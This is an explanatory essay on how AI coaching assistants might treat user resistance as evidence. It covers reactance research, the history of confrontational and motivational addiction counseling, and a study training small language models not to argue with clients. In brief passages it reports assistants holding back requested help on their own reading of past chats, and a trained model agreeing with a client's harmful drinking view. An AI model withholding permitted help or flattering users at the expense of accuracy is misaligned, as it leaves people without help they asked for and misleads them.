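# When an AI should read user resistance as information rather than an obstacle

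## What user resistance is and what it can tell a system

User resistance is anything a person does that works against what a system or human helper is trying to get them to do. People resist software when they dismiss a suggestion, argue with an answer, mute a notification or delete an app. A designer can treat this resistance as an obstacle to get around, or as evidence that the system has the wrong goal or is pursuing it badly. Designers face this choice more often now that assistants built on language models remind people of things, coach them and act for them over weeks, and start many of the conversations themselves.

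Suppose an assistant reminds its user at seven every morning of a plan to run for half an hour four days a week. On Monday the user types "not today". From Tuesday to Thursday the user doesn't answer. On Friday the user writes, "Will you leave me alone about the running."

Monday's reply is a refusal, an explicit no to a request, offer or suggestion. The three days of silence are disengagement, which means leaving or ceasing to respond, with or without saying so. Friday's message shows distress, in this case anger. If the user had added that so much running is bad for the knees, the message would also have been pushback, an objection to something the system has asserted or proposed. These forms differ in how much they reveal. The system can at least tell what the user is refusing, but it can't tell from silence whether the user even saw the reminder.

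*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. For fourteen days, a language-model coach called PITCH messaged twelve graduate students every morning to ask for a plan and every evening to ask how the day had gone. In the 336 conversations, the students took up suggestions, bargained over them, corrected the coach's assumptions, and at times resisted or dropped out of the exchange. PITCH caused some of the trouble because it was rigid, took its turn too early and promised too much.

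Users seldom explain themselves. Drawing on 250,000 conversations with an AI, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found that people who ran into difficulty gave terse commands or expressed vague dissatisfaction, leaving the assistant to fix the problem. A system that receives a message like "Not today" has to infer the reason or ask.

### Six explanations for the same behavior

At least six explanations fit the week of the exercise plan, and each calls for a different response.

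| Explanation | What may lie behind "not today" | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is wrong | The user has taken up swimming, or now runs happily without reminders | Drop or replace the plan |
| The goal is right but the method or timing is wrong | Seven o'clock is when the children need breakfast | Keep the plan, move or reword the reminder |
| The user distrusts the system | The user suspects that an insurer sees the missed runs | Disclose who sees the data and let the user stop the sharing |
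| The user has misunderstood | The user thinks anything short of half an hour is worthless | Explain that a ten-minute walk counts |
| The user lacks the means | A sore knee, no safe route, no free half-hour | Work on the obstacle |
| The user wants different things now and in the long run | The user wants to be fit by summer and to stay in bed this morning | Hold to the plan in whatever way the user agreed to beforehand |

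A response that works in one of these cases can be a bad one in another. Encouragement may get the late sleeper out of bed, but it will only annoy someone with an injured knee. Dropping the plan suits the swimmer, but for the late sleeper it would be capitulation, which means responding to resistance by dropping a goal the person still holds.

Studies of people who quit health apps show how mixed the causes are. Mattli, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention for Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 108 people aged 65 and over through a twelve-week program built partly on exercise videos. Lack of time is a common reason for quitting such programs, so this one offered its sleep and relaxation units one after the other to keep the load down. But a lighter schedule helps only people who are short of time, and just 56% of the participants finished. *Reasons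 for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study* reports that, of seventeen psychiatric outpatients who dropped out of another app, four had not noticed the push messages and three found them annoying. Some might have stayed if they had received more messages, and others if they had received fewer, but a usage log shows only that they stopped. These patients gave an average of 2.82 reasons each, so there may be no single cause for a system to find when a user goes silent.

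People sometimes stop using a system because it has already helped them. *Usage of a Web-Based eHealth Intervention for Women With Stress Urinary Incontinence* found that some women lost motivation for their home pelvic-floor exercises because the training had no effect, and others because their symptoms had improved and training no longer seemed urgent. In *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016) surveyed 193 people who had stopped tracking their exercise, money or location. Of the former exercise trackers, 45.6% had tired of the effort, 13.2% had stopped because their lives had changed (a high-risk pregnancy, an injury), and 11.8% had learned what they needed. One of them explained that "once I had that plan, the Fitbit was no longer necessary".

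Distrust was rare among the exercise trackers but common among those who had tracked their location, 45.2% of whom quit over who might see the data. Distrust is different from dislike of change, and *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception and reluctance to change as separate motives. As for missing means, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) cites an analysis of human exercise counseling in which clients and counselors talked a lot about barriers. Clients whose counselors used more strategies aimed at those barriers improved more on a survey about barriers. That is a correlation, but it suggests that "what's getting in the way?" is a better reply to "not today" than a second reminder.

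Bad timing is the easiest explanation to test, because a developer can change the timing and leave the content alone. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counted how often programmers rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read it. They rejected 8.3% of suggestions that quickly when there was no delay, 1.1% with a fixed delay, and 0.3% when the delay adapted to the programmer's responses. Those early rejections carried almost no information about the quality of the code. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players objected to interruptions from PEARL, an agent that helps people through a game, one because it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Yet several of them liked its explanations when they sought them out.

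### Reactance

Pressure can also produce resistance, however good the advice is. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened experience reactance, an urge to reassert it. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory in four steps. A person believes they are free to do something; someone threatens or removes that freedom; the person feels an urge to restore it; and they act on that urge. They may do what they were warned against, encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever made the threat. Kindness can also cause reactance, for example when someone feels pressed to return a favor. Friday's outburst may therefore have been a reaction to pressure and had little to do with running.

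Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes an early experiment by Brehm and Sensenig in which subjects playing a cooperative game received a note from their partner. Nearly 70% went along when the partner listed the options and stated a preference, compared with fewer than 40% when the partner told them what they "should" do.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine situations such as planning a fast-food dinner after choosing a healthier diet because of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them. On a seven-point scale of how much people felt their freedom was threatened, a blunt version ("You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke") scored 2.75, and a polite version that suggested an alternative scored 2.00. The blunt wording also made people angrier (2.45 against 1.73) and persuaded them less (2.62 against 3.44). The imagined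 person already held the goal, so the difference came from the wording. The scores are low, though, and are averaged over two short exchanges per person about imagined decisions, ranging from dinner to air travel. Some participants also found the polite chatbot boring, which is a significant drawback for a system that writes to people every day.

One remedy is to keep the goal but offer more ways to reach it. Schumpe and Leander (2025) argue that people can avoid reactance if they have other ways to get what they want. For the exercise plan, those might be a swim or a walk at lunch. Motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids arguing for it, also keeps the pressure low.

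The end of resistance is also hard to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who fail to regain a freedom may stop feeling reactance and feel something like defeat instead. If the user of the exercise assistant starts typing "ok" the following week, they may agree, or they may have given up on being heard.

### Evidence about what?

Resistance may be evidence about what the user wants, how the system is behaving, or what is true in the world, but it is not equally good evidence for all three.

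User resistance is usually most informative about the user's wishes, within the limits of what the person did. If a user says "Not today" on Monday, that is clear evidence about Monday but weak evidence about the rest of the month. A pattern of resistance can also be strong evidence about the system's own behavior, though a single rebuff is not. If the user always says no at seven and never at noon, or if many users snap after the third reminder, the reminders are the likely cause.

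Resistance by itself is poor evidence about facts in the world. If the user says that four runs a week will ruin their knees, they may be right, and the assistant should check. But neither their anger nor their confidence helps settle whether the claim is true. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, had students choose among four invented granola bars, two of them plainly better than the others. When a health magazine recommended one of the good bars, 70.6% of students chose it, compared with 92.9% when the magazine advised against it. Advice from a stranger in a shopping mall made no significant difference. The groups were small, about sixteen students each, but a second experiment found the same backlash among students who expected to receive the bar they picked. Those who had heard the expert advise against the good bar rated their confidence at 9.50 out of 10,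 compared with 7.27 across the other conditions, although contrary expert advice ought to make people a little less sure. A third experiment did not find higher confidence than in all the other conditions, so the confidence result is shakier than the effect on choice.

Keeping the three apart lets the assistant concede one without conceding another. It can stop the reminders at once, because the user plainly wants that, and still not agree that running ruins knees unless the evidence supports it. Changing its account of the facts to calm the user down would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

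### Who set the goal

It matters whose idea the exercise plan was. If the user wrote it, the assistant can weigh that earlier wish against what the user wants on Monday. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which draws on public reports by users, describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn the architecture. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined because of that rule, and the programmer was delighted. In other reports, users had set no such rule, but assistants still held back on current requests because of their own reading of past chats, for instance that the user had already announced several "final attempts".

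If an employer's wellness scheme set the plan, the user may never have wanted to run at all, so there is no basis for appealing to what the user "really" wants in the long run. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* examines a similar case, in which a college requires students to run with a particular app and monitors the results. It proposes that students will experience this as a threat to their freedom.

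Even when users resist a rule, the people it protects can have a good claim. In January 1972, Dade County, Florida, banned phosphate detergents to reduce water pollution. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, reports interviews with housewives there seven to nine weeks later. Of those forced to give up their usual brand, 71% thought phosphate-free detergent cost more to use, compared with 30% of those whose brand had come out in a phosphate-free formula. Mazis attributed the difference to reactance. The housewives' annoyance was useful evidence about how the ban had affected households, but not about whether phosphates pollute water.

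A company's goals can drift away from its users' without anyone intending it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Bloom, an exercise app tested with and without a language-model coach. The coach raised time spent in the app fivefold, while physical activity stayed about the same in both groups. People with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves about missed goals, so the extra time was not simply wasted. But a company that judged the coach by time in the app would consider it a great success, and would count a user who had learned to run without the app as a loss. Such a company could easily start using dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make or hinder ones they want to make.

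Developers decide much of how a system handles resistance before the user's first message. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected twelve open-source code repositories for AI companions, assistants and their components. Assistants used timers and stored memories to keep tasks going. Companions used the same mechanisms, but more often treated the relationship itself as sufficient reason to message the user. After a user refused, some systems enforced a limit in code, while others relied only on an instruction to the model. Users cannot tell from the conversation which kind of limit applies.

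### Giving way and persisting

One view is that resistance should make a system revise what it is doing. The user knows about their bad knee, their children and their job, while the system has only a few lines of text. If the system stops too early, the user can restart it in a moment, but if it persists too long, it provokes reactance or teaches the user to ignore it. Epstein and colleagues interviewed someone who was still ignoring emails from the budgeting tool Mint five years after quitting it. A designer who attributes every refusal to a lack of willpower also discards the evidence that would reveal a bad plan.

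The opposing view is that good help sometimes has to persist, because people lapse just when they need it. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) followed one runner training for a half marathon with a language model that replied only when messaged. The runner often didn't open the chat in busy or low periods, so the coach couldn't help when it might have mattered most. Less reactance also doesn't always mean more exercise. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which an impolite robot made people feel more competitive and work out harder.

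The survey of former trackers has evidence for both sides. Among people who had tracked their exercise, 16.2% had quit because of the effort and felt guilty about it, while only 2.9% had quit for the same reason and felt freed. One man who had thought he could manage alone said of stopping, "I regret it deeply." Among people who had tracked their location, nobody reported guilt, and a third had quit over data sharing and felt freed. People typically start tracking their location out of curiosity rather than to change a habit, which probably explains much of the difference. But guilt doesn't prove that a pushier app would have helped, and Epstein and colleagues preferred programs for people who want to resume over "nagging notifications".

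Both sides could accept persistence that the user has asked for in advance. The half-marathon study proposes roughly that, with the user's explicit consent, the coach would get in touch after missed runs, without coercion, and the user would control how often and at what hours. But suppose the user of the exercise assistant had agreed in January to an option reading "keep at me even when I say no". Friday's message may be the kind of lapse the option was for, or it may be a change of mind, and the January agreement can't settle which. The assistant should probably stop the reminders, ask once, at a calmer hour, whether the user still wants the plan, and act on a "no".

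## Problem drinkers and the counselors who argued with them

Addiction counselors face a harder version of the exercise assistant's problem. Many of their clients want both to stop drinking and to continue, and a client who says "I don't have a problem" may half believe it. For several decades, many American counselors dismissed such statements as symptoms.

*The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces counselors' habit of arguing with problem drinkers partly to the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout. In the 1940s and 1950s, Tiebout argued that alcoholics had inflated egos and elaborate defenses that kept them from seeing themselves accurately. He thought recovery required surrender, which a therapist could hasten by breaking down those defenses. On this theory, clients had a drinking problem whether they admitted it or not, and those who denied it were also in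 denial, so nothing a client said could count against the diagnosis.

The methods that followed were harsh. In 1958 Charles Dederich, less than a year sober, founded Synanon, a Californian community of former addicts. Its central activity was the Game, a group session of verbal attack and ridicule. By the mid-1970s more than 500 American treatment programs had copied Synanon. In 1967 Hazelden, a treatment center in Minnesota, began putting some patients in a "hot seat" while the others went through a list of 23 traits, 22 of them defects. The *Wall Street Journal* described a company's medical director telling an executive who denied that he drank too much, "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say."

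In an interview with White (2012), in *The Psychology of Addiction Recovery*, the psychologist William Miller recalled a summer internship in 1973 at a veterans' hospital in Milwaukee. He knew nothing about alcoholism, so he mostly listened to the patients. When he later read that alcoholics were pathological liars, he thought the ones he had met in Milwaukee must be unusual. White and Miller argue that confrontation produces the denial it is meant to cure, because people who feel accused defend themselves and the counselor takes the defense as proof of denial.

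Confrontation also did badly in trials. White and Miller found no clinical trial in four decades that showed it worked. In a Canadian trial with 100 offenders, eight weeks of confrontational group therapy did no better overall than routine treatment, and offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more often after it. When another team showed patients videotapes of themselves drunk, 56% dropped out, compared with 10% of a control group. In a third trial, 70% of the families trained to confront the drinker at a surprise meeting never held one.

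By then Miller had promoted a rival method for more than twenty years, and other researchers are less categorical about confrontation. *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. Some heavy users find confrontation supportive when it comes from family or friends, but it tends to backfire when trust or respect is missing.

### How an argument starts, and how to avoid one

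Miller came to his alternative partly by accident. He had trained nine counselors for a trial of behavior therapy, and three supervisors ranked them by how well they understood their clients. Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009) that this ranking predicted two thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the type of therapy did. The exact figure is unreliable with only nine counselors, but it led Miller to look at how counselors talk. On a sabbatical in Norway, he role-played difficult clients with young psychologists, who kept stopping him to ask why he had said something. Their questions drew out his main rule, that the client should voice the arguments for change. He published a description in 1983 and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick as motivational interviewing (MI).

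Miller and Rollnick (2013) explain in *Motivational Interviewing* how a well-meant conversation turns into an argument. The helper feels an urge to fix what seems wrong by telling the person what to do, which they call the righting reflex. But the person is usually ambivalent and already knows the arguments on both sides, and when the helper takes one side, the person takes the other. The more a counselor argues for sobriety, the more the client defends drinking, which does harm because people tend to believe what they hear themselves say.

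Suppose a doctor sends a man to a counselor. The man says his wife worries about his drinking, but he has never missed a day of work. A confrontational counselor replies that plenty of alcoholics hold down jobs. The man says his father drank more than he does and lived to 85. The counselor tells him this is denial. "You'd decided I was an alcoholic before I sat down," the man says, and from then on he is defending himself.

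A counselor using MI might answer the same opening with "Work is going fine, and your wife is worried." The man says that she found him asleep on the kitchen floor in March. The counselor says, "That must have scared her." He admits that it scared him too, but says he likes a drink in the evening. The counselor replies, "You enjoy that drink, and you don't want another night like the one in March. What would you like to be different?" The man has given his own reason to drink less, without the counselor supplying one or agreeing that all is well.

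The counselor in this version still chooses what to repeat. *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* describes a questionnaire that includes the case of a young man who wants to stay sober but can only afford to live with a brother who drinks. One reply repeats his wish to stay sober. Another focuses on the brother and suggests that a relapse would be the brother's fault. Both sound like listening, but they steer the conversation in different directions. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* analyzes 109 sessions with heart patients who smoked. After the coach reflected something about quitting, the patient's next statement favored quitting 76% of the time. After a reflection about continuing to smoke, the patient argued for smoking 58% of the time.

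### The 1993 trial

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) compared two counseling styles. It offered 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, a two-session "check-up" in which a counselor assessed their drinking and told them how it compared with other people's. The drinkers were randomly assigned to three groups. Two groups got the check-up at once, one from a counselor who tried to persuade them and confronted their objections, and the other from a counselor who listened and drew out their own concerns. The third group waited. The same counselors delivered both styles, so better staff could not explain a difference between them.

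The check-up seemed to help. Participants' drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. Those who got the check-up at once cut down significantly more than those who were waiting for it. Coders who listened to the session tapes could tell the two counseling styles apart. Miller and Rose report that clients of the listening counselors resisted about half as much and used about twice as much change talk, meaning statements in favor of changing.

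Clients in the listening group cut their drinking by 69% and those in the confrontational group by 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant and, with so few people, could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that a counselor's style changes what clients say in the room, but not that the assigned style changed how much they drank.

From the tapes, the researchers counted what each counselor did, whatever style they were supposed to be using. The result people usually quote is that the more a counselor confronted, the more the client was drinking a year later (r = .65). Clients who resisted more in the sessions also drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the amount of change talk did not predict their drinking.

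These are correlations, and the randomization doesn't rule out other explanations for them. *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B1*, a British guide to the research, raises the obvious one, that the heaviest drinkers exasperated their counselors into confronting them. If so, confrontation is a sign of a difficult client and does no harm of its own. The guide still calls a real effect probable, given later research.

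### Changing the counselor and keeping the client

An experiment published eight years earlier had already addressed part of this objection. In *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, Patterson and Forgatch (1985) began by coding videotaped therapy sessions moment by moment. Clients became more likely to resist when therapists taught or confronted them, and less likely when therapists supported them or made it easier for them to talk. As with the 1993 correlation, the cause could run the other way, since a client's resistance may provoke the therapist to lecture.

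So they ran a further study in which therapists taught and confronted on purpose. It used an ABAB reversal design, in which the therapist alternates between two styles (A, B, A, B) with the same client. Resistance went up when the therapists taught and confronted. Miller and Rose describe it as rising and falling in steps as the therapist changed style.

A stubborn client would have resisted in all four phases, and a tiring client might have resisted more over time, but neither would have relaxed each time the therapist did. The experimenters decided when the therapist's style would change, so the client's behavior could not have provoked the confrontation. Surprisingly, teaching had the same effect as confrontation, which is awkward for behavior therapists, whose job is largely to teach.

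The experiment measured resistance within sessions and did not follow anyone for a year. It shows that confrontation causes resistance, and the 1993 tapes show that resistance is correlated with later drinking. But the resistance a counselor provokes may not be the kind that leads to drinking. A client who snaps at a lecture and one who has privately decided to keep drinking may both score high on a resistance scale.

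Not all resistance comes from the therapist. *Observation of client resistance* describes an earlier study of 27 families who sought help managing their children. Their resistance varied with the stage of treatment and with whether they had chosen to come or an agency had sent them.

### Sustain talk and discord

In their first edition, in 1991, Miller and Rollnick used "resistance" for any talk that favored staying the same. By the third edition they had divided it into sustain talk, which is the client's own case for not changing, and discord, which is friction between client and counselor. A man who says that his father drank and lived to 85 is using sustain talk. If he says that the counselor had made up their mind before he sat down, he is expressing discord.

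The older term, "resistance", also put the blame in the wrong place. A guide from the UNC School of Medicine points out that it almost always made the client responsible, when the clinician might be tired, pushing too fast, or want the change more than the client does. The newer term, "discord", describes a problem that involves both people.

Sustain talk is information about the client's decision, such as what drinking does for them and what they would lose by stopping. It is normal even in a good session, and the counselor doesn't need to apologize for it or rebut it. Discord is information about the counselor's own conduct, and the counselor should repair the relationship before doing anything else. In the UNC guide's example, a client asks how old the clinician is and how they could possibly understand. The clinician reflects the doubt and asks what being understood would look like. If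 the clinician has caused offense, a plain "I didn't mean to lecture you" is enough. A counselor who confuses sustain talk with discord will either argue in defense of their own bad manner or apologize to a client who was only thinking aloud. The same distinction applies to an AI system, where some resistance is evidence about what the user wants and some is evidence about how the system is behaving.

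Miller and Rose describe a trial in which adding a single session of motivational interviewing to drug treatment made no overall difference. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein rated from the tapes how strongly clients committed themselves to giving up drugs as the session went on. Among the 72% who did well over the following year, commitment rose steadily. Among the rest, it fell when the therapist presented the results of their assessment and again when the therapist asked them to agree to a plan. The two groups started out alike in drug use and motivation. The manual, which Miller himself had written, required therapists to complete both steps in one session, so they pressed on with clients who weren't ready.

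This explanation came after the fact, and people who were going to relapse anyway might well have balked at a plan. Still, the therapists had learned a method built around responding to resistance, and they followed a checklist instead. An app that works through a fixed sequence of prompts could fail in the same way.

### Which parts of the method matter

In MI's theory, a skilled counselor brings out more change talk and less sustain talk, which leads the client to change. Researchers have tested each step, with uneven results.

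Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *The long view of meta-analysis*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarizes the results. The techniques that motivational interviewing recommends were associated with much more change talk (clients' arguments for changing), as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, they were also associated with more sustain talk (arguments for staying the same). Advising, confronting and directing were associated only with more sustain talk. The amount of change talk did not predict better outcomes, but a higher proportion of change talk in what the client said did. More sustain talk predicted slightly worse outcomes. The results did not support the idea that the counselor's empathy and general manner drive the effect.

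A study from Goa, India, fits this pattern. Lay counselors had treated men who drank harmfully, using a short program based on MI that had beaten enhanced usual care in a randomized trial. In *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019) studied 50 of the treated men, half of whom had recovered. They measured the counselor's skill in the first session, the client's talk in the second and his drinking at three months. Men who argued less for drinking in the second session drank less later, but how much they argued for change made no difference. The order of measurement helps because the drinking at three months cannot have caused the earlier talk. However, the sample was small and the analysis was exploratory, with a looser threshold for significance than usual.

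Even a firm link between sustain talk and drinking wouldn't show that the talk causes the drinking. A man who says he will go on drinking may just be predicting accurately. Miller and Rose accept something similar about commitment talk. They write that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to work, so commitment talk may be a sign of a private decision rather than its cause. If the same is true of sustain talk, a counselor who gets a client to stop voicing objections loses a source of information and may change nothing else.

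Some trials have tried to identify which parts of MI work. The Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* describes one with 139 adults who wanted to drink less. All of them received brief advice. One group then got four sessions of full MI, and another got four sessions with MI's warmth and respect for choice but without its techniques for drawing out change talk. The rest were encouraged to cut down on their own. Full MI produced more change talk, but over eight weeks all three groups went from about 30 drinks a week to about 25. An earlier trial by the same researchers had also found no difference. Stronger commitment in the first week predicted cutting down.

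These volunteers had already decided to drink less, so they had little ambivalence for MI to resolve. They also answered questions about their drinking twice a day in some weeks, which may have helped all of them. But in another trial, which Miller and Rose cite, a four-session form of MI reduced heavy drinking among moderately severe problem drinkers more than nondirective counseling or a single feedback session did. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) reports that, across the field, MI's effects on substance use are small to moderate and vary a good deal.

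The case against arguing with clients is therefore stronger than the case for any particular alternative. *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B1* reports a reanalysis of three trials in which counselors were already fairly good at MI. Getting better at it made surprisingly little difference to clients' drinking, while a single confrontation or piece of unsolicited advice was associated with worse results. The dismantling trial suggests it matters that the advice was unsolicited, because its participants had come for help with cutting down, and they did as well with brief advice as with anything else.

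### Steering a client

A skeptic might say that motivational interviewing (MI) is only a more polite way of overcoming resistance. The confrontational counselor and the MI counselor both want the drinker to drink less, and the MI counselor has found a method he is less likely to notice. The founders' own language lends some support to this view. Miller and Rollnick write that in MI "people talk themselves into change, based on their own values and interests", and remark that any successful salesperson knows the client should voice the reasons. They also consider it a step forward when someone who sees no reason to change becomes ambivalent, even though that person was content before the counselor arrived.

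Their defense rests on the second half of the quotation. The reasons have to be the client's own, the decision stays with the client, and the counselor is supposed to work for the client's welfare, not the clinic's or their own. A salesperson can appeal to a customer's own reasons without working for the customer's welfare. So Miller and Rollnick hold that the more a counselor stands to gain from a particular outcome, the less right they have to steer the client toward it, especially if they also have power over the client.

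They also want counselors to decide deliberately whether to steer at all. They think a counselor may lean toward change with a man whose drinking is wrecking his liver and frightening his wife, but has no standing to prefer one answer when someone is deciding whether to have a child or donate a kidney. There the counselor should stay neutral, taking care to give the arguments for and against the same time and interest, because asking more about one side is enough to tip the conversation.

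This is a reasonable rule, but counselors have to apply it themselves, and the hard cases arise when they answer to someone else. The questionnaire for criminal justice staff includes a man who tells his officer that the drug tests are only meant to put him in jail, and that he needs help. The questionnaire classes the reply "It seems like you are really looking for some help at this point" as drawing out change talk. The reply fairly reflects his request for help, but it ignores his accusation that the officer is working against him, which is clearly discord. An officer who can send him to jail should answer the accusation first, by telling him what the tests are for and what will happen if he fails one.

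## Language-model counselors trained not to argue

In motivational interviewing (MI), a counselor has to respect a client's objections to changing while keeping the conversation focused on change. A counselor who learns only to avoid arguments might drop the subject. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested whether this happens to language models. They trained three small models not to confront clients. All three became less likely to keep the client's goal in the conversation, and only two became more respectful of the client's position.

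### Two scores and four outcomes

Chen and colleagues scored single replies to sustain talk on two scales from 0 to 3.

Goal persistence measures whether the reply stays with the change the client came to discuss. A reply scores 0 if it drops the subject or agrees that no change is needed, 1 if it drifts, 2 if it stays on the subject, and 3 if it also invites a next step. Relational attunement measures whether the reply respects the client's autonomy and responds to what they said. Arguing, warning or giving unrequested advice scores 0, and generic sympathy scores 1. Accurately reflecting the client's position scores 2, and reflecting the feeling behind it or affirming the client's freedom to choose scores 3.

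The persistence scale doesn't measure tone, so a lecture can score 3. Agreeing with the client doesn't raise a reply's attunement score, even if the reply is warm. If 2 or more counts as high, the two scales give four combinations of high and low scores. The invented replies below respond to a man who says, "I like a drink in the evening, and I've never missed a day of work."

| Outcome | Persistence | Attunement | Sample reply |
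|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | High | High | "You enjoy that drink, and work is fine. Where does your wife's worry fit in?" |
| Capitulation | Low | High | "That drink is how you unwind. Maybe there's nothing here to change." |
| Confrontation | High | Low | "A steady job won't protect your liver. You need to cut down this week." |
| Collapse | Low | Low | "Life can be stressful. Do you have plans for the weekend?" |

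Before they were trained not to argue, the models argued far more often than they gave in. They confronted the client in 24% of replies (Llama-3.1-8B), 35% (Qwen3-8B) and 60% (Qwen2.5-7B), and capitulated in only 3% to 8.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models push too hard when a client resists because developers train them to be helpful and assertive. These percentages come from a setting that makes replies more varied and exposes more failures. When Qwen3 gave its single most likely reply instead, it rolled with resistance 85% of the time.

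### How the training worked

Preference optimization trains a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Some developers take the preferences from live users' ratings, but Chen and colleagues built theirs from scored counseling replies. Their method, direct preference optimization, takes a conversation, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

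$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Each fraction compares $p$, the probability of a reply to that conversation under the model in training, with $p_0$, its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.41 when $\beta$ is 0.5, the value used in the main runs.

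The formula doesn't include the reason a reply was rejected. In one of the training pairs, a client doesn't know where to begin. The preferred reply expresses sympathy and asks what feels most important. The rejected reply says to start with the client's drinking, and tells them to set a quit date and look into an inpatient program. Both scored 3 for persistence. But only the rejected reply mentions drinking, so a model could learn from this pair to stop giving orders, to stop mentioning the drinking, or both.

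The conversations came from AnnoMI, a collection of 133 transcripts of demonstration counseling sessions, some good and some deliberately bad. Chen and colleagues found 452 points where a client used sustain talk. They used 298 for training and kept 142 on other topics for the final test. The training sets drew on the same pool of good replies and differed only in their rejected replies. In one set, the rejected replies capitulated to the client, for example by warmly suggesting that a coffee lover leave the habit alone. In another, they confronted the client, and other sets mixed the two kinds.

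At first, the rejected replies were scripts written by another language model playing a bad counselor. The counselor models learned to tell these from good replies but kept talking to clients as before, because they were already very unlikely to produce the scripted replies. Their behavior changed only after Chen and colleagues added failed replies that the counselor models had produced themselves.

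### What happened when confrontation was the only mistake

For each of the 142 test conversations, a separate language model compared unlabeled replies from the trained model and the original. It chose the reply that better maintained the goal and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. Ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no change. Each figure below averages three training runs in which only confrontation was penalized.

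| Model | Confrontation before training | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 38% | 55% |

Persistence fell in all nine runs. Attunement rose on Qwen3 and Llama but not on Qwen2.5, even though it had confronted clients the most and so had the most room to improve. When Chen and colleagues allowed the model to move further from the original Qwen3 by lowering $\beta$ to 0.05, its persistence win rate dropped to 26% and its attunement win rate rose to 73%.

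Two exchanges with Qwen3 show both effects. A student says his drinking is normal at university. The original model asks whether he has thought about his health, relationships and schoolwork. The trained model answers, "If you're not concerned, that's okay too, but it's good we're talking about it." That reply leaves him free to disagree without ending the conversation.

In the other exchange, a client says he doesn't chug his beers but has "five or six throughout the entire evening". The original model replies that this "can still be binge drinking" and asks how he feels about that. The trained model calls his remark a good point and adds, "It's about how the drinking happens rather than the total amount." The persistence score falls only from 3 to 2, which seems generous, since the scoring rules give 0 to a reply that accepts a client's harmful view as simply correct. A counselor could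 have dropped the warning without agreeing with him.

Penalizing capitulation had almost no effect. On Qwen3 the win rates were 52% for persistence and 53% for attunement, both indistinguishable from no change. Chen and colleagues explain that the models rarely capitulated, so the training had little to correct. That is plausible for Qwen3, which was trained on 499 pairs. The other two models produced so few capitulating replies that their training sets held just 20 and 47 pairs, too few to rule out an effect. Llama became slightly less persistent, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

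Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs to discourage both confrontation and capitulation, but their own attempt didn't solve the problem. When half the rejected replies were confrontations and half were capitulations, Qwen3's win rates were 42% for persistence and 58% for attunement, so it still gave up some persistence for attunement. A better mixture might work, but a model that seldom capitulates produces few real examples of capitulation to train on.

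### A one-sentence instruction

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3 without training it, adding one sentence to its instructions to reflect the client's position and honor their autonomy without arguing, "while keeping the session's direction open". Attunement rose to a win rate of 81%, a much larger increase than with training. The win rate for persistence was 45%, not significantly below 50%.

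This is good news for anyone building such a counselor, because an instruction takes little effort to write or change. But the persistence result comes from one run on one model, and its margin of error runs from 37% to 53%. That range includes the trained model's score of 40%, so the instruction may also have reduced persistence somewhat. The comparison is also uneven, because the instruction covered both goals while the training penalized only one mistake.

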